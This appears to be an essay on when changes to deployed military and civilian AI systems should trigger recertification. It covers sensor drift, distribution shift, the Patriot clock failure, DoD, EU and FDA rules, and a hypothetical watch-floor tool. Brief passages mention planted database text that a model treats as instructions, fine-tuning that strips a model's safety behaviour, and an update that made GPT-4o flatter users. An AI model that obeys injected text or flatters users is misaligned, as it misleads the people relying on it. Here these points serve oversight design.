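The tone instruction is the hardest case. A full review would be excessive for a line such as "Write in short, confident sentences." Yet the lines that xAI blamed were largely about tone, and Anthropic's was about length, with an effect that weeks of tests missed. An instruction to sound confident could also lead the model to drop the word "possible" from a weak detection. In a short review, trained officers could read drafts from both versions for a shift or two and check that the new drafts keep every warning and expression of doubt.

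Read-only access to a database does not let the model change anything outside the tool, but it brings new text into the model's input. Anyone who can write to the database can influence the drafts, by mistake or by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. The model's search terms also leave the tool, so the database's search logs could reveal which tracks the watch floor is worried about. Reviewers should test the model with the database connected and include some false and hostile entries.

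Letting the model send messages needs the fullest examination, and in some legal systems it might also change the system's intended purpose. The owner can get most of the benefit from a smaller change in which the model drafts messages and an officer sends them.

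## New sensors, changed operating conditions and new evidence

A system can behave differently than it did at certification if its inputs change, even when its weights, prompts and tools stay the same. For example, a technician may have replaced a camera, or traffic in the area may have grown. Sometimes neither the system nor its inputs have changed, but someone has discovered that the original tests were wrong.

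### From the sensor to the model

Several processing steps lie between a scene and the grid of numbers an image classifier receives. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) describe these steps for thermal cameras. The sensor typically measures with 12 to 16 bits of detail, which the camera then reduces to 8 bits, or 256 shades of grey. Most of the recordings they reviewed show signs of automatic gain control, which adjusts the grey scale to each frame.

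Suppose a thermal camera scales each frame so that the lowest reading is black (0) and the highest is white (255). In a frame with readings from 6,000 to 8,000, an object at 7,000 appears medium grey (128). If a flare with a reading of 14,000 enters the frame, the same object appears nearly black (32), although its temperature hasn't changed. In one recording, a sudden change of contrast coincided with a detector losing a drone that was still visible.

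Maintenance can alter these steps without touching the model:

- A replacement camera may have a different lens, resolution and method of gain control.
- New firmware, the software built into a radar, may filter out weak echoes that the old version passed on.
- Stronger compression saves bandwidth but can smear an object only a few pixels wide.
- Recalibration changes the reading that a given temperature produces. The new readings may be more accurate, but the model trained on the old ones.

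Lenhard and her colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured how changing the camera affects drone detection. They used recordings of the same drone flights made simultaneously by two thermal cameras, one from FLIR and one from InfraTec. They trained one detector on each camera's recordings of a harbour and tested both on recordings of a university campus. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed drones and false alarms.

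| Detector trained on | Score on FLIR images | Score on InfraTec images |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR images | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec images | 0.614 | 0.690 |

Which camera the detector had trained on made little difference on FLIR images but a large difference on InfraTec images. An owner who upgraded to the InfraTec camera for its higher resolution could therefore have been badly disappointed by the results. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, which may explain part of the gap.

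Some camera changes do little harm. *UniISP* (2026) reports that image-processing software trained only on Sony cameras gave a detection score of 32.1 on low-light Nikon images, 2.1 points below the baseline for raw images.

A change of sensor can reduce accuracy much more when the images come from radar. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), the statistics of radar images are highly sensitive to the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested how well six pretrained models sorted ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The images came from two radar satellites, GF-3 (a resolution of about 1.5 metres) and Sentinel-1 (about 20 metres). Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three types,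 is 33.3 per cent for a model that guesses at random. The best model scored 73.4 per cent when trained and tested on GF-3 images, but 36.8 per cent when trained on GF-3 and tested on Sentinel-1. With training on Sentinel-1, the score fell from 53.2 per cent on Sentinel-1 images to 32.0 per cent on GF-3 images.

Ordinary accuracy can hide such a failure. Another model, Prithvi, was trained on Sentinel-1 images and classified 64.5 per cent of the GF-3 images correctly by labelling almost every ship a cargo ship. It recognised no tankers or fishing vessels. Its balanced accuracy was only 36.0 per cent even on Sentinel-1 images, although Awais and colleagues present the failure as caused by the change of satellite. Prithvi would have failed a test that scored each type of ship separately, even before any change of sensor.

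Engineers can test a change in processing by running the same stored raw readings through the old and new versions and comparing the model's labels image by image. They need the raw readings because they generally cannot recover them from the 8-bit images. To test a new camera, they need to record with it alongside the old one for a period.

The people who maintain a sensor may belong to another unit and not know that a certified model depends on it. The certificate should therefore name the unit responsible for each sensor, and that unit should have to give notice before installing new firmware.

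### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021), a paper for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, lists seasonal changes, unexpected events and new technology among its causes. Novak expects most deployed systems to encounter distribution shift, probably more than once.

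Let X be the input, such as an image, and Y the correct label. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a label is correct for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the standard definitions.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Snow falls on a region where a model learned to recognise tanks in summer. The images differ, but a tank is still a tank. |
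| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A holiday doubles the number of airliners. Each airliner looks the same as before. |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | A country that launched a satellite every week starts launching a missile every week, from the same site and on the same type of rocket. |

Label shift seems harmless because the model's error rate for each type of object stays the same, but it can completely change how far users should trust a label. Suppose the watch-floor classifier recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mislabels 2.7 per cent of other objects as missiles. By Bayes' rule,

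P(missile | label "missile") = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.027(1 − p)),

where p is the share of tracks that are missiles. If one track in ten is a missile, as it might be in a test set, 80 per cent of the "missile" labels are correct. If one in 1,000 is, only 3.5 per cent are correct. Officers who learned to use the tool on the test images would trust the label far too much.

Real shifts are often mixtures, and it may be impossible to tell from the data which kind has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish covariate shift from label shift from data alone. If bright images become more common, for example, the background may be warmer or there may be more missiles. Software can report the change, but explaining it takes someone who knows what has happened in the region.

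### Places, seasons and traffic

Weather, terrain and civilian traffic change regardless of the model, and testers can sample them in advance. A detector's miss rate can vary widely with such conditions. Lenhard and colleagues' reference detector missed 12 per cent of drones over water, 22 per cent against the sky and 68 per cent in urban areas. It missed 65 per cent when the drone was about as warm as its background and 38 per cent otherwise. These conditions overlap, so the figures do not isolate each one's effect. But the overall share missed ranged only from 42 to 54 per cent across the study's seven detectors, so the conditions made more difference than the choice of detector.

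The geographical distance a model is moved is a poor guide to the size of the shift it faces. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) tested models that predict a ship's course from its broadcast position reports. They trained one of them, TrAISformer, on one side of a line of longitude near Houston and Galveston and tested it on the other. Its average error one hour ahead was 24.6 kilometres, compared with 2.2 kilometres in the waters it was trained on. TrAISformer divides longitude into numbered strips, and 99.9 per cent of the test cases lay in strips that never appeared in its training data. A smaller model uses distances from the ship's own position, and its error rose only from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres.

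In *EnvShip*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) moved a different model from Danish to US waters. Its average error in predicting the next ten minutes rose from 87.0 to 101.5 metres, while the same type of model trained in US waters had an error of 92.8 metres. About 6 metres of the rise came from US traffic being harder to predict, and about 9 from the model's lack of local training. This model lost little accuracy when moved across the Atlantic, even though TrAISformer had become useless after a short move along one coast.

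### Missions, users and adversaries

Changes of mission and user result from decisions, so somebody can report them. Suppose a commander starts using the watch-floor tool's "debris" labels to warn satellite operators of collisions. The tests measured how often the classifier confused debris with missiles, and may not show whether it finds every dangerous fragment. Handing the tool to a relief unit that has never practised opening the image behind a label is also a change, even if the unit has the same task. In both cases, whoever signs the order should file the report.

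An adversary's new tactics are harder to deal with because the adversary conceals them and can choose the conditions in which the model does worst. The drone detector missed 54 per cent of drones in the full test set, but an adversary who flew only when drones were as warm as the background could expect it to miss about 65 per cent. Average results from representative tests therefore overstate how well a model will perform against an adversary who knows its weaknesses. Intelligence staff may be the first to learn of a new decoy or flight pattern, so they should have a duty to tell the owners of the models it could affect.

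### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to a timekeeping error. Patriot did not use machine learning, but the case shows how use alone can take a system beyond the conditions its designers assumed.

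Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army generally put its batteries in permanent positions to defend against Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. By 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

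After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is about one part in a million too small. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.34 seconds.

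| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would lie outside the range gate.

The Army had two weeks' warning. US commanders did not attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared a recorder might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders did. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift of the range gate after 8 hours. Officials knew that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but officials did not use the data to calculate this limit. They considered the Israeli experience atypical and assumed that other users did not run their systems for 8 hours at a time.

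They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

Skeel adds that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the same clock error in both should have cancelled out. But one of the Army's wartime modifications had introduced a more accurate conversion of clock time in only parts of the program, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. On this account, an incomplete software change created the fault, and running the system for a long time made it serious. Even so, the same software put the range gate 7 metres off after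 one hour and 687 metres off after 100 hours.

Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. But with a stated limit of 8 hours' continuous running, the crew would have known to restart the system, even if nobody had understood the fault.

### New knowledge about an unchanged system

The Israeli data gave the Army new evidence about the battery at Dhahran, although the battery itself had not changed. Such evidence can come from an incident, a tester who discovers a weakness, a mistake found in the original tests, or a failure in another system of the same design.

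A mistake in the test data is easy to overlook because the system may still be working as well as before. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found that TrAISformer's one-hour error looked 23 to 25 per cent lower when the same ships appeared in both the training and test data than it was for unfamiliar ships. The effect on the smaller model was 2 per cent or less. Published results for TrAISformer also came from generating 16 predictions for each ship and scoring only the one closest to the truth, which nobody on a ship or a watch floor could identify in advance. This scoring method reduced the error by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2.

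The watch-floor classifier could have a similar flaw if images of the same missile launch appeared in both its training and test sets. Anyone who discovers this should report it, even if the classifier has made no known mistake in service, because the authority approved it based on an inflated test score.

Among the events that people with security clearances must report, an arrest is the closest equivalent to the discovery of a weakness in a deployed model. Both give an agency new information about a person or model it has already approved, and both may turn out not to matter. But police record an arrest on a definite date in a database that the vetting agency can search. A weakness in a model may appear only in a contractor's list of faults, a research paper or an allied navy's log, and the contractor may lose money by reporting it. However, a weakness is often quicker to resolve, because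 a tester may be able to reproduce the fault the same day, while a criminal case can take months.

Contractors, testers and operators should therefore have a duty to report any serious failure or weakness within a few days of finding it. The authority also needs a register of systems that share a model or sensor, so it knows whom to warn.

A warning should state the conditions under which the system fails and the point at which it fails. The Army's message about "very long run times" gave users nothing they could act on. An owner who receives a warning should check the facts before deciding it doesn't apply. The Patriot Project Office could have asked battery crews how long their systems had been running.

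### Limits written into the certificate

A rule that people must report what they have done covers an engineer retraining a model or a supplier releasing a new version, but not a change that nobody made, such as a warm winter. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) tells the services to monitor for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, but people can monitor effectively only if they know what to look for.

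One remedy is to write measurable limits into the certificate and treat crossing any of them as a trigger event. The Department of Defense uses the same idea for individual attacks. Under its directive, an autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within a time period, area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

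The watch-floor tool's certificate allows up to 40 tracks an hour. If an airline opens a new route, traffic could rise from 38 tracks an hour to 42 without anyone making a decision about the tool. A simple counter can show that traffic has passed the limit, which gives the officer on duty something definite to report.

Such limits are crude. The tool will not suddenly fail at the forty-first track, and the ship-tracking results show that a geographic boundary can affect one model greatly and another hardly at all. Crude limits are acceptable as long as crossing one leads to a report and an examination rather than automatic loss of the certificate.

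Limits set separately for each condition can also allow combinations that nobody tested. If testers tried the tool in the north in winter and in the south in summer, a certificate that allows "both regions, both seasons" also covers the north in summer and the south in winter. The certificate should list the tested combinations instead. A more serious problem is that people can set limits only on conditions they have thought of and can measure.

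### Statistical detection

The other remedy is software that looks for unusual inputs. The simplest kind runs a two-sample test, which compares recent inputs with a reference set and calculates how likely it is that a difference that large would arise by chance. This test often flags harmless changes.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a method, called CALD, that tries to detect only harmful shifts. It works on models that classify rows of a table, such as patient records, and needs no correct labels for the new data:

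1. The owner sets aside a small group of familiar cases with known labels, called the anchor set.
2. The model classifies a batch of new cases, and the software records its answers.
3. The software briefly trains the last part of a copy of the model to do two things at once: classify the anchor set correctly and contradict its own answers on the new batch.
4. The software measures the copy's error on the anchor set.
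5. It raises the alarm if this error is unusually low compared with the results of the same procedure on batches of familiar data.

A low error is a warning because it suggests that the new cases are very different from the anchor set. The copy can then easily learn to contradict its original answers on the new cases without damaging its answers on the anchor set. If the new cases resembled the anchor set, this training would damage those answers.

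The probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen alarm level and K is the number of familiar batches. With α at 5 per cent and 99 batches, the limit is 6 per cent, or up to 22 false alarms a year for a system that checks one batch a day. This guarantee applies only if the owner fixes the settings in advance. It does not cover the main results of Nguyen and colleagues, who chose some settings using data they knew had shifted.

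CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts across 14 datasets and raised fewer alarms over harmless shifts. However, the mathematical proof that it works covers only extreme shifts. The proof's central condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it, although the two goals interacted as expected on nine of them.

No method of this kind can detect a pure concept shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a monitor without labels calculates some function of the inputs, and if P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of that function. This also applies to CALD, which uses labels only for the old cases. When the country in the earlier example replaces its weekly satellite launch with a missile, the images look normal, so the monitor raises no alarm and the classifier continues to label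 every missile a satellite. Monitoring how much weight the model gives to each part of its input doesn't help either, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows with a formal example.

New kinds of object can also escape detection. Awais and colleagues left one type of ship out of the training data and tested whether various measures of uncertainty were higher for that type. For GF-3 images, a measure based on distance from the training data was higher for a tanker than for a familiar ship 88 per cent of the time with the best of the six models. For Sentinel-1 images, the same measure did no better than chance.

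Detecting concept shift requires correct labels for some of the new data, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes obtaining them as costly and slow. Random samples are enough to find common errors but not rare ones. At 40 tracks an hour, the watch-floor tool handles about 28,800 tracks a month. If four of them are the relabelled rocket, a random sample of 100 has only a 1.4 per cent chance of including at least one, so analysts would do better to investigate every launch.

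Declared limits should be the main safeguard, because they give a named person something definite to report. Statistical detection is useful for changes that nobody foresaw, and an alarm should count as a trigger event. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds.

### The watch-floor tool in another ocean

Suppose the authority certified the watch-floor tool for the North Atlantic, and a command in the Pacific wants to use it with the same weights, code and system prompt.

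| Subject | In the Pacific | Who or what would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Two other satellites of the same design | The sensor names in the data |
| Region and season | Warmer sea, different cloud and viewing angles | The position of each track |
| Workload | Up to 55 tracks an hour | A counter |
| Officers | A staff who have never used the tool | Training records |
| Meaning of an image | A local satellite rocket that also serves as a missile | Intelligence staff, or analysts after a launch |

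The first four changes cross limits in the existing certificate, and the command can identify all of them before the move. The commander should report the plan in advance, as someone with a security clearance does before travelling abroad. A statistical detector would add little here, because it would probably miss the rocket and flag the warmer sea, which everyone already knows about.

The owner could then run the classifier on archived recordings from the Pacific. If the archive contains 30 missile launches and the classifier recognises them all, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, the owner would need about 300 launches, which the archive may not contain.

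The language model needs testing too, although it receives only text. When a track crosses the 180th meridian, its longitude changes from 179° east to 179° west. The object has moved two degrees, but a program that subtracts one longitude from the other gets 358. If the drafting program calculates speed this way, the summary could describe an airliner as faster than any missile. A single simulated track across the meridian would expose this fault, which no test in the North Atlantic would have done.

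## Which changes are material

Someone has to decide whether a reported change is material. The White House memorandum of June 2026 says that no company should be able to "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval, but that phrase is not among the 11 terms it defines.

Rules that specify which changes are material use four kinds of test: how far the system differs from what the authority approved, whether the authority foresaw the change, how large the change is, and how it affects safety. These tests often give different results for the same change.

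### Difference from what was approved

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs a senior review by three top officials before formal development and another before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if any of these features "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval:

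- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

The reasoning is that the officials accepted the risks of a particular weapon in particular circumstances, and their judgement does not extend to other weapons or circumstances. Most of the list concerns how the weapon is used, so a weapon can need a new review even if its software has not changed. The test also compares each new version with the approved one rather than the previous one, so ten small modifications count together.

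The directive does not define "substantially", and the scope of an approval depends on how the officials worded it. Approval to use a weapon in the Baltic in summer would not cover using it there in January, but approval for "coastal waters" would cover almost any coast in the world, including many where nobody has tested the weapon.

This test can be too lenient, most clearly when a model is retrained. The retrained model can have the same missions, environments, targets, expected countermeasures, architecture and training procedure as the old one and still behave differently. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of a model that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images. The test can also be too strict. Moving a ship-tracking model from Danish to American waters is a large change of environment, but it added only about 15 metres to the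 model's average error.

The directive applies only to weapons, so it would not cover the watch-floor tool. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research centre, proposes a wider definition of a weapon system that would include software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. The watch-floor tool labels tracks but selects no targets, so it would probably fall outside even that definition, though the authority could still borrow the test.

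### Retesting and operating states

The U.S. Department of Defense separates the duty to test from the duty to seek a new approval. After a weapon's initial operational test, in which military users try it under realistic conditions, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. The duty to test applies to changes of any size, so even a minor bug fix needs a test, though it does not need a senior official's signature.

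The tests must also look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that describes the system's status. A state transition matrix records which states the system can move between. For an imaginary drone that intercepts other drones, a simple version might look like this:

| From | To standby | To search | To track | To attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes, on command | No | No |
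| Search | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Track | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Attack | Yes | Yes | No | – |

Suppose an update adds a fifth state, "return to base". The new state needs its own tests. It also creates eight possible transitions, one to and one from each existing state, and engineers have to find out which can occur. A drone that could go straight from returning to attacking would be a very different weapon. Because the matrix has changed, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may order new operational tests of the whole system.

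Checking for changes in a table of allowed transitions works well when programmers write the transitions explicitly. But retraining a drone's recognition model leaves the table unchanged. The drone could already go from tracking to attacking, but after retraining it might do so when it sees a rescue helicopter.

For machine-learning models, a matrix that records how often each transition occurs would be more useful than one that records only which transitions can occur. Engineers could run the old and new versions through 1,000 simulated scenes with no legitimate target. If the old version moved from tracking to attacking in 2 scenes and the new one did so in 20, the frequency matrix would show the difference, but the simpler matrix would be the same for both. The test would still miss a change in how the model responds to helicopters if none of the scenes included them.

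### Whether retraining needs a new approval

In 2022, while the Pentagon was preparing to revise an earlier edition of the directive, Gregory Allen asked it to specify how the senior review would handle retraining. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, he warned that requiring a new review for every retraining could make a formidable process insurmountable. At that time, no part of the department had attempted the review.

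Allen proposed that officials examine the process for updating a model instead of each new model. They would decide whether the method of producing new training data was acceptable and whether the tests could tell a reliable update from an unreliable one. They would also list the new features that would require another review. Allen compared this with how the car industry regulates software updates.

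The January 2023 edition does not mention retraining. Its closest provision is a requirement to test whether a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time. The department does not state whether such reprogramming reopens the approval.

The answer depends partly on what "algorithms" means. If it means the model's architecture and training procedure, routine retraining changes no algorithm. A program office under time pressure will naturally prefer this reading. But if it means the calculation that turns an image into a decision, every retraining changes an algorithm, because the weights are part of that calculation.

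A new edition could resolve this. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed revision would shorten testing and weaken review. His six questions covered topics such as friendly fire, civilian harm and interference by adversaries, but not changes to weapons already in service. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and no new edition appears to be public.

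The 2023 wording still allows Allen's proposal, because officials could include a retraining process in the scope of their approval, which would then cover the models that process produces.

### Foresight and purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

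An examiner who has already considered a change does not need to consider it again. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are explicitly excluded from substantial modifications under the Act. The system must stay within the limits set in that assessment.

CERRE illustrates the definition with an imaginary retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment covered none of this, the change is probably substantial. Four smaller changes are harder to classify.

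| Change to the recruitment software | Why it might be substantial |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | It affects more people and ranks them for jobs outside the original assessment |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Its performance may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own menu | The risks may change without any new code or training data |
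| The vendor replaces the underlying foundation model | Its accuracy changes significantly |

The first of these changes seems to go beyond routine use, because software assessed on how well it ranks applicants for shelf-stacking jobs could do badly at ranking applicants for accounting jobs. Whether the other three are material depends largely on what the vendor planned for. If the original assessment examined a range of cut-offs, choosing another cut-off within that range should not require a new assessment.

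The definition fails when a change is planned but its effects are unforeseen, as in the earlier hospital example. An examiner can foresee that a supplier will recalibrate a model without foreseeing how the new scores will affect another company's patient alarm.

A series of small updates could also avoid recertification, since none might be substantial alone. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether such updates add up to a substantial modification, though it wants regulators to weigh the extra burden. It also recommends generally exempting routine changes. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and they would presumably benefit from this exemption. The recommendation still has some merit, because requiring recertification after every update would discourage companies from fixing their systems.

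EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems until late 2027 or 2028, depending on the kind of system. As of June, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE wants them to cover changes to safeguards and human oversight as well as changes to models. An authority for military systems should cover all of these too, because a change such as removing an officer's approval step would not show up in the software's output.

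The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the watch-floor tool even in Europe.

### One third of the original computation

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most powerful class of models and a third of 10²³ for others.

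The Commission uses computation as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risks. Engineers can estimate the amount of computation before they start, two people will usually get about the same answer, and using a number avoids arguments about the meaning of "substantial".

A threshold of a third of the original training computation is a very poor guide to changes in behaviour. Meta trained Llama-2-7b on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a given model, the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold corresponds to about 667 billion tokens. Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety behaviour of the chat version of this model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, five times over. Even if each example had been 500 tokens long, that would make only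 25,000 tokens, about 27 million times fewer than the threshold.

Edits to prompts, thresholds and permissions require no training computation, so this test would never count them. The test would also overstate some changes. If the watch-floor tool's engineers retrain the classifier from random weights every quarter, they use about 100 per cent of the original computation each time, even when the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one.

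The threshold determines who must document a modified model and meet the other duties of a provider. The Commission did not design it to determine whether a model is still safe for a particular job, and expected few modifications to reach it at first. A certifying authority might use the amount of computation as a reason to examine a change more closely, but never as a reason to skip the examination.

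### Hazards, critical functions and use

Aviation authorities start from the effect of a change. US regulations call a change to an aircraft's design "minor" if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. In practice, US airworthiness reviews turn on questions such as these:

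1. Could the change create a hazard or make an existing one worse?
2. Does it affect a function that is critical to safety?
3. Does it alter how people use the aircraft, or the conditions in which it flies?

The size of a change does not determine how much it affects safety. Reversing one plus sign in flight-control software could crash an aircraft, while replacing the whole cabin entertainment system might affect only the passengers' entertainment. The U.S. Air Force applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapon software when it chooses among its three levels of verification.

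For the watch-floor tool, the hazards would include a missed missile, a false report of an attack and a summary that obscures the classifier's uncertainty. Lowering the classifier's threshold changes the balance between the first two, so it is material even though the edit is only two digits long. Changing the colour of the tool's menus is probably immaterial, however many lines of code it takes, unless officers rely on colour to notice a warning.

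The weakness of this test is that someone has to predict a change's effect before observing it. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a prediction can fail. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. In 2016, during development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing judged that the revision did not make the hazard more serious, and did not send the FAA a new safety assessment. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the revision. MCAS later reacted to faulty sensor readings in two crashes, which killed 346 people.

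The effects of changing a machine-learning model are much harder to predict than those of changing conventional software like Boeing's, whose instructions engineers could read. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, but the update made the model flatter users. Engineers who fine-tune a language model to correct its date format can honestly answer "no" to all three questions and still be wrong.

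A change should count as material if engineers don't know whether it will have a material effect. With ordinary code, they can often rule out an effect by tracing what the change touches, but with a language model they can seldom rule one out before testing.

### Changes approved in advance

All four tests apply to a change that someone has made or is about to make. An authority can also decide in advance which changes it will accept and on what conditions. The most developed version of this approach is the predetermined change control plan in US medical-device rules.

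The maker of a medical device must normally apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrained its model every month might have to apply 12 times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan for a device that uses AI into three parts, and an authority could ask the owner of the watch-floor classifier for the same three.

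| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | A version for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the maker can test | Up to four retrainings a year on images from the same two sensors and regions, with the same recipe |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass marks set in advance | A fixed share of missile images in the training data, a limit on errors for each label, and a week running beside the old version |
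| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | The effect on false alarms, on officers' workload and on the language model's summaries |

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It shows users how to move the probe and detects when an image is good enough for diagnosis. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan on AI highlighted the maker's use of a change plan for future modifications. Such a plan suits the software's intended use because the maker can have specialists judge whether images taken with a new version are still good enough.

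A plan must keep the device within its intended use. Suppose a company sells software that helps dermatologists assess photographs of moles. A plan could allow the company to retrain the software on more photographs, or to add phones with similar cameras if the software passes the same tests on them. The plan could not cover selling the software to patients for use at home, because patients aren't trained to spot a bad answer. Nor may the company release an update under the plan if the update fails its tests. By law, a maker needs a new authorisation before releasing a significant change that departs from the plan.

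Retraining the watch-floor tool's classifier and switching between thresholds are good candidates for a plan, because the owner controls both and testers can count the resulting errors. A new version of the language model is a bad candidate, because the owner can't specifically describe a model that the supplier has not yet built. The plan could save time by describing how the owner will test the new version, but the authority should still examine the results before that version enters service.

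### Whether a plan defines materiality away

A developer who writes the plan has some influence over which later changes count as material. CERRE notes that providers of high-risk systems have a "strategic choice" in how broadly they define the first assessment. Under the EU definition, the more changes a provider plans for, the fewer can count as substantial modifications. A company could therefore list every change it might want to make and never be assessed again.

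Where the authority approves a developer's change plan, the developer must show in advance how it will test each change listed, so a broader plan takes more work to justify. An examiner can strike out any change for which the evidence is thin. The objection to broad plans would be decisive if developers approved their own. The authority should reject a plan to "retrain as needed to improve performance" because it sets no limit that an examiner can check.

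Part of the objection still holds, though. An authority with too few specialists might approve a plan it does not fully understand, and a mistake in a plan affects every update made under it, rather than just one as in an ordinary review. The developer also knows the pass marks years in advance and can tune each new version to reach them.

A limit on the loss from each retraining can still allow a steady decline if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the plan allows each retrained classifier to find up to half a percentage point fewer missiles than the previous version. After eight retrainings, or two years, the classifier could be finding 4 points fewer than the certified version. Comparing every version with the certified one would cap the total loss at half a point, at least on the test images.

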